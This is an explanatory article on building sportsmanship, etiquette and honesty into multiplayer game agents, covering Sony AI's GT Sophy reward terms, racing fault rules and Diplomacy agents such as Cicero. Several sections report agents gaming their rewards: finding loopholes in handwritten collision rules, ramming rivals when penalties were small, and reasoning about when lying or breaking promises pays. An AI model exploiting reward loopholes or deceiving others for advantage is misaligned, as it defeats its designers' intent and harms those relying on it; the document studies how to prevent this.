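# Building sportsmanship, etiquette and honesty into agents for multiplayer games

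## Conduct rules in competitive games, and what a reward for winning leaves out

In games, a conduct norm is a rule of behaviour that players expect one another to follow and that the score does not fully capture. Sportsmanship, etiquette and honesty are the familiar kinds. For example, a racing driver does not ram the car ahead, and an ally makes the move he promised. Two computer programs made building such norms into machine players a practical problem. Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), which Sony AI built for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo Sport, beat a team of four of the world's best players in October 2021. Cicero, from Meta AI, played 40 games of the negotiation board game Diplomacy in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

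Both programs learned at least partly from a numerical reward for doing well. Their developers found that such a reward leaves out a good deal of conduct, but what it leaves out, and why, differs between the two games.

### Learning from a reward

An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Ten times a second, GT Sophy receives the positions, velocities and accelerations of its own car and the cars near it, and returns two numbers, one for throttle or brake and one for steering. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the game. The probabilities matter because an agent that always does the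 same thing in the same position is easy to exploit.

The reward function is the formula that gives the agent a number at each step. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy that makes the long-run total of those numbers large. The agent acts and collects its reward, and training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. Nobody has to write down how to overtake, which Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) count among the method's advantages in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. The same feature makes the method awkward for teaching manners, because nothing in training pushes the agent toward behaviour that the formula omits.

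An early problem with GT Sophy shows how an agent can neglect what its reward leaves out, though the problem didn't involve manners. The main part of its reward was progress, measured as the metres the car had advanced along the track's centre line since the last observation. That was enough to produce a very fast driver on an empty track. In a race, however, an agent behind a sufficiently fast opponent learned to follow it, because following earned plenty of progress and overtaking risked a crash. Wurman and colleagues had to add a separate reward for gaining ground on nearby cars before the agent would try to win.

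Many game-playing agents train by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. This approach has strong theoretical support in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In these games, sound self-play methods converge to a policy that will not lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee does not extend to a race with eight cars, where two drivers who collide can both lose out to the other six, or to a board game in which seven players form alliances.

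### How stewards judge a collision

On real circuits and in professional simulator events, human judges called stewards review racing incidents and decide which driver, if any, to penalise. A small amount of unintentional contact between cars is common and acceptable, and stewards look at the context, including how the contact affected the cars in the moments that followed. In Gran Turismo, a penalised driver loses time because the game forces the car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until the penalty has run out.

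The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), the governing body of world motorsport, wrote sporting regulations for its 2019 Digital Cup, which drivers contested in Gran Turismo Sport. The regulations define a reportable collision mostly by its consequences, namely whether the driver who hit the other car gained an advantage, or the opponent lost a place, left the track, spun or suffered damage. Other listed incidents need no contact, such as blocking with more than two changes of direction, or braking where the track does not call for it. The final entry is "other unsportsmanlike conduct", which seems hard to express in code. A listed incident only opens an investigation, and the stewards then decide whether to penalise the driver. Penalties can be as severe as 99 seconds or disqualification.

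Formula 1 has tried to define more of this precisely. The FIA's *Formula 1 Driving Standards Guidelines* (2025) set geometric tests for when one driver must leave another room in a corner. To be owed room, a driver overtaking on the inside must, among other things, have the front axle at least alongside the other car's mirror before and at the apex, roughly the innermost point of the driver's line. A driver overtaking on the outside must have the front axle ahead of the other car's at the apex. A programmer could compute these tests, but the FIA insists that they are guidelines, not regulations. It also lists questions that the cars' positions don't settle, such as whether the move was late or "optimistic", what the drivers could reasonably have seen or anticipated, and how old each car's tyres were.

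Stewards' decisions can look inconsistent to outsiders. GTPlanet's *Competitors and Viewers Criticize Stewarding at FIA GT Championship's Nurburgring World Tour* describes two collisions at one Gran Turismo event. In the first, a Porsche driver apparently made an error that let an Aston Martin draw alongside, then stayed on the normal racing line and ran the Aston Martin into the barriers. The stewards gave a five-second penalty. In the second, a Lamborghini driver did much the same to a Corvette, and both drivers lost a qualifying place for the final as a result. The stewards called it a racing incident and gave no penalty. The Corvette was on the inside and the Aston Martin on the outside, so under the later Formula 1 tests the Corvette would, if anything, have had the better claim to room.

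The stewards may still have been right. GTPlanet concedes that they had telemetry that neither viewers nor drivers could see, and in *Guiding principles*, an interview about Formula 1 stewarding, the FIA defends rulings that seem inconsistent on television in the same way. Either way, training an agent on such rulings remains difficult, because the facts that separate a foul from an accident may not be visible in the collision itself.

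GTPlanet's other complaint was that the penalties were too small. The stewards seemed never to give more than five seconds for a single incident, while the victim might lose ten or more. A driver could calculate that a collision was worth the penalty. Most people who race will not do this, or at least not often, but an agent that maximises its reward constantly weighs gains against penalties, and a penalty smaller than the gain from a crash will not deter it.

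### Diplomacy, where lying is legal

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a Great Power of Europe in the years before the First World War. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the map has 34 supply centres. Every power starts with three, except Russia, which starts with four, and the other twelve start empty. A power can maintain one army or fleet for each centre it controls, and the first to hold 18 centres, a majority, wins. The surviving players may also agree to a draw, or the group may set a limit on turns or hours.

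All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so an army needs support from a second unit to push another army out. That unit may belong to another player, which is why people negotiate. Players talk, often in private, for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later turn. Then everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same moment, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before deciding whether to keep their own.

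During the talks players "may say anything they wish", and no agreement binds them, even a written one. The rulebook's example of a blocked move includes a lie, mentioned in a parenthesis, which carries no penalty. The Russian player has told Germany that he will move his army out of Prussia, but orders it to hold. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin behind it, so none of the units moves. Renegade Game Studios uses the case to explain how one stationary unit can hold up a line of others.

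Nor does it show up in the score. Researchers who train agents for Diplomacy need a number for games that end without an outright winner, and Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used the sum-of-squares rule. If player *i* holds C_i supply centres at the end, the score is

C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²).

Suppose three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centres. The squares are 289, 100 and 49, so the scores are about 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. The formula has no other inputs, so a broken promise affects the scores only if it changes how many centres someone holds.

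### Enforced norms and added norms

Causing a crash breaks the rules of racing, and a steward can penalise the driver. The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, so an agent that lied whenever it helped would still be playing correctly. Sony AI was therefore trying to reproduce a norm that the sport already enforced, whereas Meta added one that the game does not contain. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) say in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* that they chose to base Cicero's messages on the moves it intended to play. They believed this maximised Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate, at the risk of telling an opponent where an attack was coming.

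What conduct rules require and what a reward for winning encourages can overlap. Diplomacy players can punish a liar by working with somebody else next time, and Bakhtin and colleagues stress that success in the game depends on building trust in a setting that encourages players to trust no one. Honesty may therefore help an agent gain supply centres even without a rule that requires it. How often it does is an empirical question, and an agent that is honest only because honesty helps it win will presumably stop being honest when it doesn't.

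Racing, by contrast, enforces its norm through stewards, but that enforcement was missing from GT Sophy's training. The game signalled when cars touched but did not indicate whether the contact deserved a penalty. No panel of human stewards could review every bump in a training run that lasts for days across some twenty consoles. Wurman and colleagues therefore had to write a stand-in for the stewards' judgement into the reward function, so even here the developers decided what norm the agent would learn.

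### Why winning does not teach the norm

In July 2021 Sony AI tested GT Sophy against people for the first time. Alone on the track, it beat the lap times of all three top drivers it faced. In the team races, four copies of it lost to four human drivers, 86 points to 70. MIT Technology Review's *Sony's racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)* (2022) gives penalties as a key reason for the loss, and adds that at other times the agent was too timid and gave way when it didn't need to. Takuma Miyazono, one of the human drivers, recalled that it went into corners so aggressively that it pushed them off the track.

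Some of this can be traced to the opponents the agent trained against. Wurman and colleagues give the example of a human driver who enters a difficult corner and brakes a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has raced only copies of itself has only followed cars that brake where it does, so following closely has been fast and has never caused a collision. Behind the human, the same distance is too short, so the agent hits the car and the stewards penalise the agent.

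In this case, oddly, the human made the slightly worse driving decision and the agent suffered for it. This doesn't happen in chess or Go. When a chess opponent plays a weak move, a player who has been playing soundly is at least as well off as before, so nobody has to leave a margin for the other side's blunders. On a track, leaving that margin is a large part of what drivers mean by etiquette. A collision penalty alone does not teach an agent to leave it, because copies of the agent that all brake at the same point will seldom collide in this way. The agent also has to meet opponents who brake early, which is why Sony AI mixed other kinds of driver into the training.

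In Diplomacy, the difficulty has more to do with expectations than with mistakes. The 2021 paper by Bakhtin and colleagues introduced DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play, without human games. It played "no-press" Diplomacy, a variant without messages in which players can signal only through their moves. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, France against Austria, but its results in the full seven-player game depended on the other players. An agent whose training had drawn on human games did extremely badly when the other six players were copies of DORA, and DORA underperformed when it played alone against six such agents.

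The paper's explanation is that the game has more than one equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own policy. A game with alliances may have many equilibria, each with different conventions about whom to support and what a given move signals. Self-play finds one of them, which may not be the one that people use. A player who follows different conventions from everyone else can be highly skilled and still have no allies.

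DORA's opponents in that experiment were programs, so the experiment alone shows only a clash with imitations of human play. But in the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues report that a self-play agent that was superhuman in the two-player game also did poorly among several human players, and they give the same reason, that its policy did not fit the norms and expectations of potential allies. More computing power would not fix this. For example, an agent that learned from scratch in a game with free messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out in their paper on human-regularised learning, since any code its copies shared would work just as well.

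Their own remedy was to change what the agent maximises. In place of the expected reward u alone, it maximises

u − λ · D(π, τ),

where π is the agent's policy, τ is a policy learned by imitating human games, D measures how far apart the two are (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions), and λ sets how much the distance counts. With a large λ the agent plays much as people do, and with a small one it plays mainly to win. Diplodocus, an agent trained with a version of this method, entered a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants. Two variants of it had the highest average scores among everyone who played more than two games.

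This works well for conventions but poorly for honesty. Human Diplomacy players lie, and Cicero's developers had to account for dishonest messages in the human games it learned from. Staying close to human play makes an agent easier for people to work with, but the formula has no term that would make it more truthful than they are. A developer who wants a more truthful agent has to define lying in terms that a program can check.

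## Stating a conduct rule so that an agent can be trained or checked on it

Racing needs a checkable definition of a foul, just as Diplomacy needs a checkable definition of a lie. A ban on all contact would be easy to check, but drivers accept some contact, so a usable definition has to separate whether the cars touched, who caused the contact, and whether it deserved a penalty.

In racing, contact, fault and action by the stewards don't always occur together. Two cars can touch without either driver being at fault, and a driver can be at fault for a touch too light for any steward to act on. Some fouls, such as weaving to block a rival, involve no contact.

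The game's data told GT Sophy only whether cars had made contact. Blame is harder to compute because it depends on what each driver could have done instead. Whether a penalty is due is harder still because it also depends on what the contact led to.

### Three ways to assign blame

One option is to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Stewards would label recorded collisions with the driver at fault, and the classifier would learn to predict the label from the cars' movements. It could then judge every collision in a training run. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), a technical article about GT Sophy's training, explains that the developers considered this but did not have enough labelled collisions.

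More labels would help, but probably not enough. A classifier trained on inconsistent rulings learns the inconsistency. It is also most reliable on collisions that resemble its examples, and an agent in training will cause other kinds too. If the classifier wrongly labels an unusual kind of collision as acceptable, the agent gains by causing more of them.

Alternatively, developers can write the fault rules by hand. A simple one might blame any driver who runs into the back of another car on a straight. Handwritten rules take far less data, and anyone can read and dispute them. But the agent may find a loophole, a way to break the intended norm without triggering the penalty. Sony AI wrote several such rules after talking to stewards, and the agent found loopholes in all of them.

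Other research groups have written formal rules of responsibility that assign duties in advance. Such a rule specifies which driver must keep clear and which must leave room, based on the cars' positions and speeds. A steward or a reward function can apply it to assign blame after a collision, and an agent can use it beforehand to rule out moves that would breach its own duty.

### A rule set for two karts

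Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing*, wrote two such rules for a simulated kart race between two agents. The first puts more of the duty to avoid a collision on the car behind. If d is the distance from a car's nose to the other car, then

d ≥ s₁ when the car is behind the other, and d ≥ s₀ otherwise,

where s₁ is the larger margin. Karts may therefore run close together side by side, but a kart that follows another must leave a bigger gap. This lets the leader choose a line without having to allow for a reckless move from behind.

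The track has numbered lanes, and the second rule lets a kart change lanes at most L times on any one straight. Without this limit, the leader could weave across the track and make a safe pass impossible. *ARGOS* (2024), a system for overtaking in two-car races, caps the number of blocking attempts for a similar reason. With unlimited blocking, the car that started in front would stay there.

Even a rule this simple is easy to write down incorrectly. Thakkar and colleagues' printed formula for counting lane changes adds one when the kart changes lane within a section of track, and otherwise sets the count to zero. Taken literally, it would reset the count whenever the kart stayed in its lane, so hardly any weaving would break the limit. Their text makes the intended meaning clear, and their experiments recorded many illegal lane changes, so the software evidently counted properly. But an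 agent trained with this mistake in its reward function would be free to weave.

Their main controller has two parts. Once a second, a planner searches through possible sequences of lanes and speeds for the next several checkpoints. It discards any choice that would exceed the lane limit or put both karts in the same lane at nearly the same time. The kart that reaches a checkpoint first chooses first, so the one behind has to plan around it. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning then steers towards the planned points, acting 50 times a second. Its reward includes small penalties for breaking the same rules, in case it has to depart from the plan.

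Thakkar and colleagues raced this controller against four others. The first was a neural network with no planner, which had to learn tactics and etiquette from its reward. Two more followed a racing line fixed in advance, one using a neural network and the other solving a simplified set of equations. The fourth combined the planner with the simplified equations. Each controller entered 400 races, half on an oval and half on a more complicated track.

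| Controller | Wins in 400 races | At-fault collisions per race | Illegal lane changes per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and neural network | 363 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Neural network alone | 141 | 1.32 | 1.92 |
| Fixed line and neural network | 203 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Planner and equations | 201 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Fixed line and equations | 83 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The third row complicates the case for putting the rules in the planner, which looks clear from the first two rows alone. The network on a fixed line had no planner, and its reward had penalties of the same form as those for the network alone, yet it made about a tenth as many illegal lane changes as the network alone. Presumably a kart following a line has little reason to weave. The planner's benefit is clearer in the collisions, where the network with a planner caused a little over half as many as the network on a fixed line.

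The planner did not guarantee good conduct either. When it worked with the equations, the pair broke the lane limit more than once per race. Thakkar and colleagues explain that the plan was often slightly out of date by the time the controller acted on it, so the controller swerved across the track whenever a new plan arrived. The network had learned to smooth out such jumps. The controller that followed a fixed line with the equations behaved best, but its cautious settings made it give way in close fights, and it won the fewest races.

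Under these rules, the follower can also be at fault for a situation the leader created. If the leader cuts across and leaves a gap smaller than s₁ but larger than s₀, only the follower is in breach. Thakkar and colleagues describe a race in which their agent gained from the follower's duty to keep its distance. The agent moved left and then right before a corner, within the lane limit, and the kart behind had to take evasive action and lost ground. They reasonably compare this to the defensive driving of human experts, but neither rule limits how late the leader may make such a move.

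### Blocking and leaving room

In *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried to define unfair blocking more directly. They count a defender as blocking when it is ahead of the attacker and the two cars are at most one car's width apart sideways. Their one-motion rule forbids a defender from blocking again after it has stopped. Under their enough-space rule, a defender that isn't already blocking may not start when the attacker is near the edge of the track and at least 1.5 metres per second faster.

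These formulas depend only on the cars' relative positions, not on which car moved. If an attacker swings out from behind the defender, moves back in and then does the same again, it will produce the forbidden sequence even though the defender is driving in a straight line. The definition can therefore be computed exactly and still attribute the violation to the wrong driver. A better version would have to check that the defender's own sideways movement caused the second block.

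The experiments also show that conduct rules depend on both drivers knowing them. Huang and colleagues simulated 50 starting positions on a straight and varied which driver took the one-motion rule into account. When both did, the faster attacker finished 4.27 metres ahead on average, and the defender never broke the rule. When only the attacker did, it tried to pass and the defender kept blocking, with a violation rate of 0.94. When only the defender did, it committed no violations, but the attacker still finished 2.10 metres behind because it expected a second block and didn't attempt the pass.

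A right-of-way rule had a similar effect in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues, 2025). The attacker gains the right of way when it is within two car lengths of the defender and offset to one side by more than half a car's width. The defender must then leave one and a half car widths on that side, if that much room was available at the time. The Formula 1 guidelines are stricter on the attacker, requiring it to be nearly or fully alongside at the apex. In 100 simulated attempts, an attacker that expected the defender to leave room passed 96% of the time. An attacker that did not account for this duty passed 29% of the time, because it expected the defender to follow the racing line and kept giving up where that line crossed the track.

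In return, only the attacker has to avoid a collision. Prignoli and colleagues considered giving the defender the same duty but decided against it, because an attacker could then drive at the defender to force it off the racing line. This is a good argument for dividing responsibility unevenly, but their simulations don't test whether an agent would learn to obey the rule, because the defender's planner treated the duty to leave room as a fixed limit. The planner also received the attacker's planned path in advance, which no real driver would have.

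None of these rule sets specifies how heavily to penalize each violation. For example, Thakkar and colleagues compute a safety score by adding up at-fault collisions and illegal lane changes, so a harmless bump counts as much as one that puts the other kart out of the race. That is tolerable when comparing finished controllers, but as a reward the score would teach the agent that both bumps are equally bad. A crude measure is also safer for checking than for training, because an agent that hasn't trained on it has had no chance to learn its loopholes.

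### Four standards of honesty

Diplomacy has no equivalent of the contact flag. A program can read every message and every order, but whether a message is honest depends on what the developer compares it with. Four standards are worth separating:

- **Truth:** every statement is true, so the comparison is with the facts.
- **Sincerity:** every statement about the speaker's own moves matches the speaker's plan at the time.
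- **Promise-keeping:** the speaker later does what the message promised.
- **Candour:** the speaker leaves nothing unsaid if the silence would mislead the listener.

An invented case shows how far they diverge. A German army holds Belgium, and the English player wants to take it with a fleet in the North Sea. The French player, who has an army next to Belgium in Burgundy, writes to the English player, "I will support your fleet into Belgium," and means it. Ten minutes later, the Austrian player warns him that an Italian army in Piedmont is about to attack Marseilles, which he owns but has left undefended. He believes the warning and orders the army in Burgundy to Marseilles instead. The English fleet attacks Belgium without support and fails.

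Judged by truth, the message turned out to be false, because he said he would support the fleet and didn't. But if he had written "I plan to support your fleet", the statement would have been true when he sent it. An agent trained only to avoid false statements could learn to phrase everything this way and still let its allies down. A truth standard can also be too strict. If the Austrian's warning was wrong and the French player passed it on in good faith, he would have said something false without lying.

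A player's message passes the sincerity test if it matched his plan when he sent it. If he then changes his plan and sends nothing further, he still passes, because there is no new message to compare with the new plan. This is the main weakness of checking messages one at a time. Meta aimed for this standard of sincerity when it based Cicero's messages on the moves Cicero intended to play.

He broke his promise, however good his reason. If a developer excused promises broken because of new information, a player could nearly always excuse betraying an ally, since every turn of Diplomacy brings new information. Conversely, a player might promise support while planning to withhold it, then give it because it suits him after all. He has kept his promise, so comparing his messages with his orders won't reveal the lie.

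The French player's choice after the warning matters for candour. When he sent his message, he was hiding nothing relevant. Once he had changed his orders, he knew that the English player was relying on something false because of that message. Briefly telling the English player before the deadline would have satisfied candour, although he would still have broken his promise. If deception means causing another player to hold a false belief for one's own advantage, the original message was not deception, but the silence afterwards arguably was.

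A candour rule with no limit would ruin the game. For instance, it might require a player to tell the German player about the attack on Belgium. A workable version could require players to correct only the false beliefs that their own messages have produced.

The standards also differ in what information a checker needs. It can test whether a player kept a promise from messages and orders alone. To test sincerity, it needs the player's plan, which a developer can record for an agent but nobody can record for a human. To test candour, it has to estimate what the listener believes, and a program can easily get that wrong.

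### Where to put the norm

After choosing a definition, a developer has to decide which part of the system should apply it. In some cases, the other players should apply it instead of the agent.

| Place | What it needs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A score for conduct that a program can compute throughout training | The agent finds a loophole, or a penalty that is too broad makes it timid |
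| Training data | Many examples of play that follows the norm | The agent also copies the bad conduct in the examples, such as lies in human Diplomacy games |
| Planner | A rule that can exclude moves in advance, and a forecast of what others will do | The forecast is wrong, or the plan is out of date when the agent acts |
| Output filter | A quick test for each message or move before it goes out | It misses unfamiliar violations, blocks harmless output and cannot supply a missing warning |
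| Choice among trained policies | Several candidates, and trials that bring out bad conduct | No candidate behaves well enough, or the trials leave out the situation that matters |
| Sanctions by other players | Players who can notice a breach and make it costly | Nobody notices, or the breach gains more than the sanction costs |
| Written instruction | An agent that can interpret language and apply it to a situation | The agent misreads the instruction, or ignores it when breaking it would help it win |

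Developers can put the same rules in both the planner and the reward, as Thakkar and colleagues did. Their network could then correct for an outdated plan, because training had penalised it for swerving.

Which rules can be used depends on when the relevant facts become available. A reward can depend on later events, so a training program can wait a few seconds to see whether the other car spun before it sets the penalty. People who choose among finished policies can watch whole races. A planner or a filter has to decide before the agent moves or sends a message, so it can only apply rules that refer to the present or to a forecast.

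This affects which standard of honesty a developer can enforce. A filter can enforce sincerity by comparing a message with the agent's current plan. It can't ensure that the agent keeps a promise, because the agent sends the message before it makes the move. To ensure that, the planner would have to store each promise and exclude later moves that break it. An agent built this way in the French player's position would have left its army in Burgundy and supported the English fleet, even if that meant losing Marseilles.

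## Collision penalties in Gran Turismo Sophy's reward

Sony AI put most of GT Sophy's etiquette into the reward, as penalties for specified kinds of contact. A penalty that covers too much contact teaches the agent to stay away from other cars, while one that covers too little leaves it free to drive into them. The developers ran into both problems before the agent's first public race.

### From timid to aggressive

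In the first version, the agent lost reward for every collision, no matter who caused it. Sony AI raced these agents against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo, and found that the agents were sometimes overcautious. They braked when a car passed them, braked too early when following another car, and gave way when an opponent came near. A human who noticed this could have got past an agent by driving at it.

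The penalty partly explains this. An agent penalized for collisions that a steward would blame on the other driver has a reason to avoid anyone who might cause one. To see the effect more clearly, Sony AI trained an agent with very large collision penalties. In races against humans or the game's built-in drivers, it pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove round the track alone. This was a sensible strategy under its reward, because the agent could make nearly as much progress on an empty track as on a crowded one.

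Wurman and colleagues then tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it had caused, using the handwritten fault rules that the agent kept finding loopholes in. When they refined the rules to try to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers still judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

Even a fairly accurate rule can produce bad driving if it misses one kind of collision. Suppose a rule penalizes the agent only when its nose hits another car's rear bumper. At some point in training, the agent pulls halfway alongside another car and pushes against its rear wheel. It gains a place without a penalty, so it learns to repeat the move.

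Even a rule without such gaps would omit a driver's duty to avoid collisions that would be somebody else's fault. Drivers can often see these coming, and good ones avoid them. An agent penalized only for its own faults has much less reason to do so, because it can hold its line and let the other car hit it, as long as the impact doesn't slow it down much. A penalty for every contact is crude, but it covers this duty.

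Just over a week before the July 2021 event, Sony AI tested its latest agents against Polyphony Digital's drivers again. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked passing attempts too aggressively. The drivers warned that officials would disqualify them from the event for poor sportsmanship.

In the remaining days the developers changed the reward, trained a new batch of agents and tested them. Training an agent to race in traffic took seven to twelve days, so they had no time to test changes one at a time. But according to GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7’s Sophy AI Project Turns Five Years Old*, Sony AI's training system eventually connected its researchers to more than 1,000 consoles, which let them try several approaches in parallel.

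The new reward had a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for clear faults. Agents trained with it committed two collision infractions in the July event, while the humans committed one. The agents also received one warning but were not disqualified. In replies to referees, published in the *Peer Review File* for their paper, Wurman and colleagues give an example of the agents' remaining timidity. On the Sarthe track, an agent slowed down and moved over to let the human driver Tomoaki Yamanaka pass.

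### The terms of the reward

The published reward is a weighted sum of eight terms. A program computes each term from two successive observations, a tenth of a second apart. In the formulas below, a prime (′) marks the later observation.

Course progress is the main term:

l′ − l,

where l is the car's distance in metres along the track's centre line. At 50 m/s, or 180 km/h, the agent earns 5 units per step. It earns no progress while it is off the course, which makes cutting corners less attractive.

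The passing bonus is

Σ_i (L_i − L_i′) · w_i,

where the sum runs over all opponents i. L_i is the distance along the centre line from the agent to opponent i, counted as positive if the opponent is ahead. The factor w_i is 1 if the opponent was no more than 20 metres behind or 40 metres ahead in at least one of the two observations, and 0 otherwise. If the gap to a car ahead shrinks from 12 metres to 11.5, the agent earns 0.5 units, and it loses them again if the gap grows back. Without this symmetry, an agent could profit by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car. A complete pass, from 40 metres behind to 20 metres in front, is worth about 60 units.

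The any-collision penalty is

−max_i c_i′,

where c_i is 1 if the agent has collided with opponent i and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the maximum, hitting three cars at once costs no more than hitting one. Fault plays no part in it. If the game's contact signal stays on for several steps, the agent presumably pays at each of them, so a long shove costs more than a tap.

The rear-end penalty is

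−Σ_i c_i′ · a_i′ · ‖v′ − v_i′‖²,

where a_i is 1 if opponent i is ahead of the agent along the centre line and 0 if it isn't, v is the agent's velocity and v_i is the opponent's. The double bars give the length of the difference between the two velocities, which is the relative speed of the cars. With speeds in metres per second, running into the back of a car at a closing speed of 2 m/s costs 4 units, and at 10 m/s it costs 100.

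Despite its name, this formula also applies to side contact with a car that is slightly ahead, because it does not test which parts of the cars touched. It also applies when the agent hits a car that braked for no good reason. Because the speed is squared, a very fast impact produces such a large penalty that it can destabilise training, so Wurman and colleagues had to limit how far the network that estimates future rewards could change in a single update.

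The unsporting-collision penalty is

−max_i u_i′.

The developers used it only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars can exceed 300 km/h. Training the agent to avoid collisions was especially hard there, and simply raising the any-collision penalty had made it very timid. The value of u_i is 1 in two situations:

- On a straight, the agent runs into the back of opponent i or sideswipes it.
- In a curve, the agent and opponent i collide, unless the opponent ran into the back of the agent.

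In all other situations u_i is 0. The formulas together give the following results at Sarthe.

| Event | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hits the back of a car on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another car hits the back of the agent | Yes | No | No |
| Agent sideswipes a car on a straight | Yes | If the other car is ahead | Yes |
| Another car sideswipes the agent on a straight | Yes | If the other car is ahead | No |
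| Another car hits the side of the agent in a curve | Yes | If the other car is ahead | Yes |
| Agent blocks a car without touching it | No | No | No |

In a curve, the agent receives the extra penalty for side contact even if the other driver turned into the agent's car. A race steward would consider this unfair, but it leaves the agent fewer loopholes to exploit.

The agent receives no penalty for blocking without contact, although blocking was half of the testers' complaint. The penalties can discourage blocking only to the extent that it risks a collision. The passing bonus encourages defence, because the agent loses reward when an opponent gains ground on it, and Wurman and colleagues count this among the bonus's benefits.

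One referee wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the paper overemphasized etiquette, which seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed. Wurman and colleagues replied that this was not strictly true, because whether a collision is acceptable depends on context. They were right about the norm in racing, but the referee's description fit the reward fairly well.

Three further terms deal with the track and the car. The off-course penalty is

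−(o′ − o) · k′²,

where o is the total time the car has spent off the course and k is its speed in km/h. At Sarthe the developers used k without squaring it, because the speeds there were so high, and doubled the penalty in the first and final chicanes, which are tight sequences of bends. They also switched off the passing bonus in those chicanes so that the agent would not cut corners to overtake. The wall penalty has the same form as the squared off-course penalty, with time spent touching a wall in place of o.

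The tyre-slip penalty is

−Σ_j min(|r_j′|, 1) · |θ_j′|,

where j runs over the four tyres, r_j is the slip ratio of tyre j and θ_j is the angle between the direction of its slip and straight ahead. It helps the agent learn to control the car, and the developers left it out at Sarthe.

Staying within the track limits is also a conduct norm, since a driver who cuts a corner gains time unfairly. Among agents that trained alone on the Maggiore track, those with the off-course penalty stayed within the limits on more laps (98% versus 90%) and had a faster lap time (114.47 versus 115.07 seconds) than those without it. Collisions are harder to deal with because a driver can gain a place by pushing another off the road.

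Later racing agents still combine a fixed penalty with a graded one. The baseline version of GT Sophy in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) receives a constant penalty for any collision with a car, and a more complex one that depends on an estimate of fault. For racing drones, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts 1 from the reward for any collision, plus an amount proportional to the speed of impact if a drone hits a wall or another drone. This graded penalty rises more slowly with speed than GT Sophy's, which is 25 times as large at five times the closing speed.

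### What a collision costs and what it earns

A developer can check whether these penalties are large enough by calculating the break-even penalty, at which the agent would gain as much from pushing past a car as it would lose. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) likewise recommends evaluating a reward function separately from the learning algorithm that will use it, and offers eight sanity checks for doing so.

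Wurman and colleagues tuned the weights by hand for each track. The sums below use the terms without weights, so they illustrate the method but don't reproduce the 2021 agent's incentives.

GT Sophy's training discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9896 per step, so a reward loses half its value after about 66 steps, or 6.6 seconds. The agent would therefore learn little from a steward's time penalty, because one served 30 seconds after a collision would count for only about 4% of its full value. A collision penalty in the reward applies at the moment of contact, so it counts in full.

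Now suppose the agent is behind a slower car, and pushing past would gain it 20 metres, which arrive three seconds later. As progress, these are worth 20 × 0.9896³⁰, or about 14.6 units. If the other car carries on at its old pace, the passing bonus counts the same 20 metres again, which makes 29.2 units. For contact that lasts one step, the agent pays 1 unit for the any-collision penalty plus the square of the closing speed v. A push at 2 m/s therefore costs 5 units and pays off, whereas one at 10 m/s costs 101 and does not. The agent breaks even when

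1 + v² = 29.2,

which is at about 5.3 m/s.

A developer could deter the gentle push too by giving the rear-end penalty a larger weight. If the other weights stay at 1, this one has to be about 7, because 1 + 7 × 4 = 29.

That assumes the agent would otherwise stay stuck. If it could gain the same 20 metres with a clean pass five seconds later, that pass would be worth 17.3 units. Pushing would then be only 11.9 units better, and a rear-end weight of about 2.7 would be enough to deter it. An agent that is good at overtaking gains less from a foul, so it needs a smaller penalty.

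If the push makes the other car spin, the agent gains more, because the passing bonus depends on relative distance and rises as the other car falls back. Suppose the agent's position is 5 metres behind the other car's at the moment of contact. By the time the agent is 20 metres ahead, perhaps within a second, it has earned 25 units against a collision penalty of 5. The 20-metre limit helps here by stopping the agent from earning more while the other car sits facing the wrong way.

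One way to remove this incentive is to leave out the passing bonus. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) did this for a small-scale racing car to avoid reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designers did not intend. Any collision also reduced the agent's reward by 25 units and ended the training run. GT Sophy's developers could not easily drop the bonus, because without it the agent had followed fast opponents rather than trying to pass them.

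A collision can also ruin the agent's own race. At 50 m/s, losing three seconds of progress reduces its reward by about 129 units, which is more than the combined penalties for ramming another car at 10 m/s. The penalties therefore matter most for collisions that lose the agent little or no progress, and an agent may avoid collisions that risk its own race even without them.

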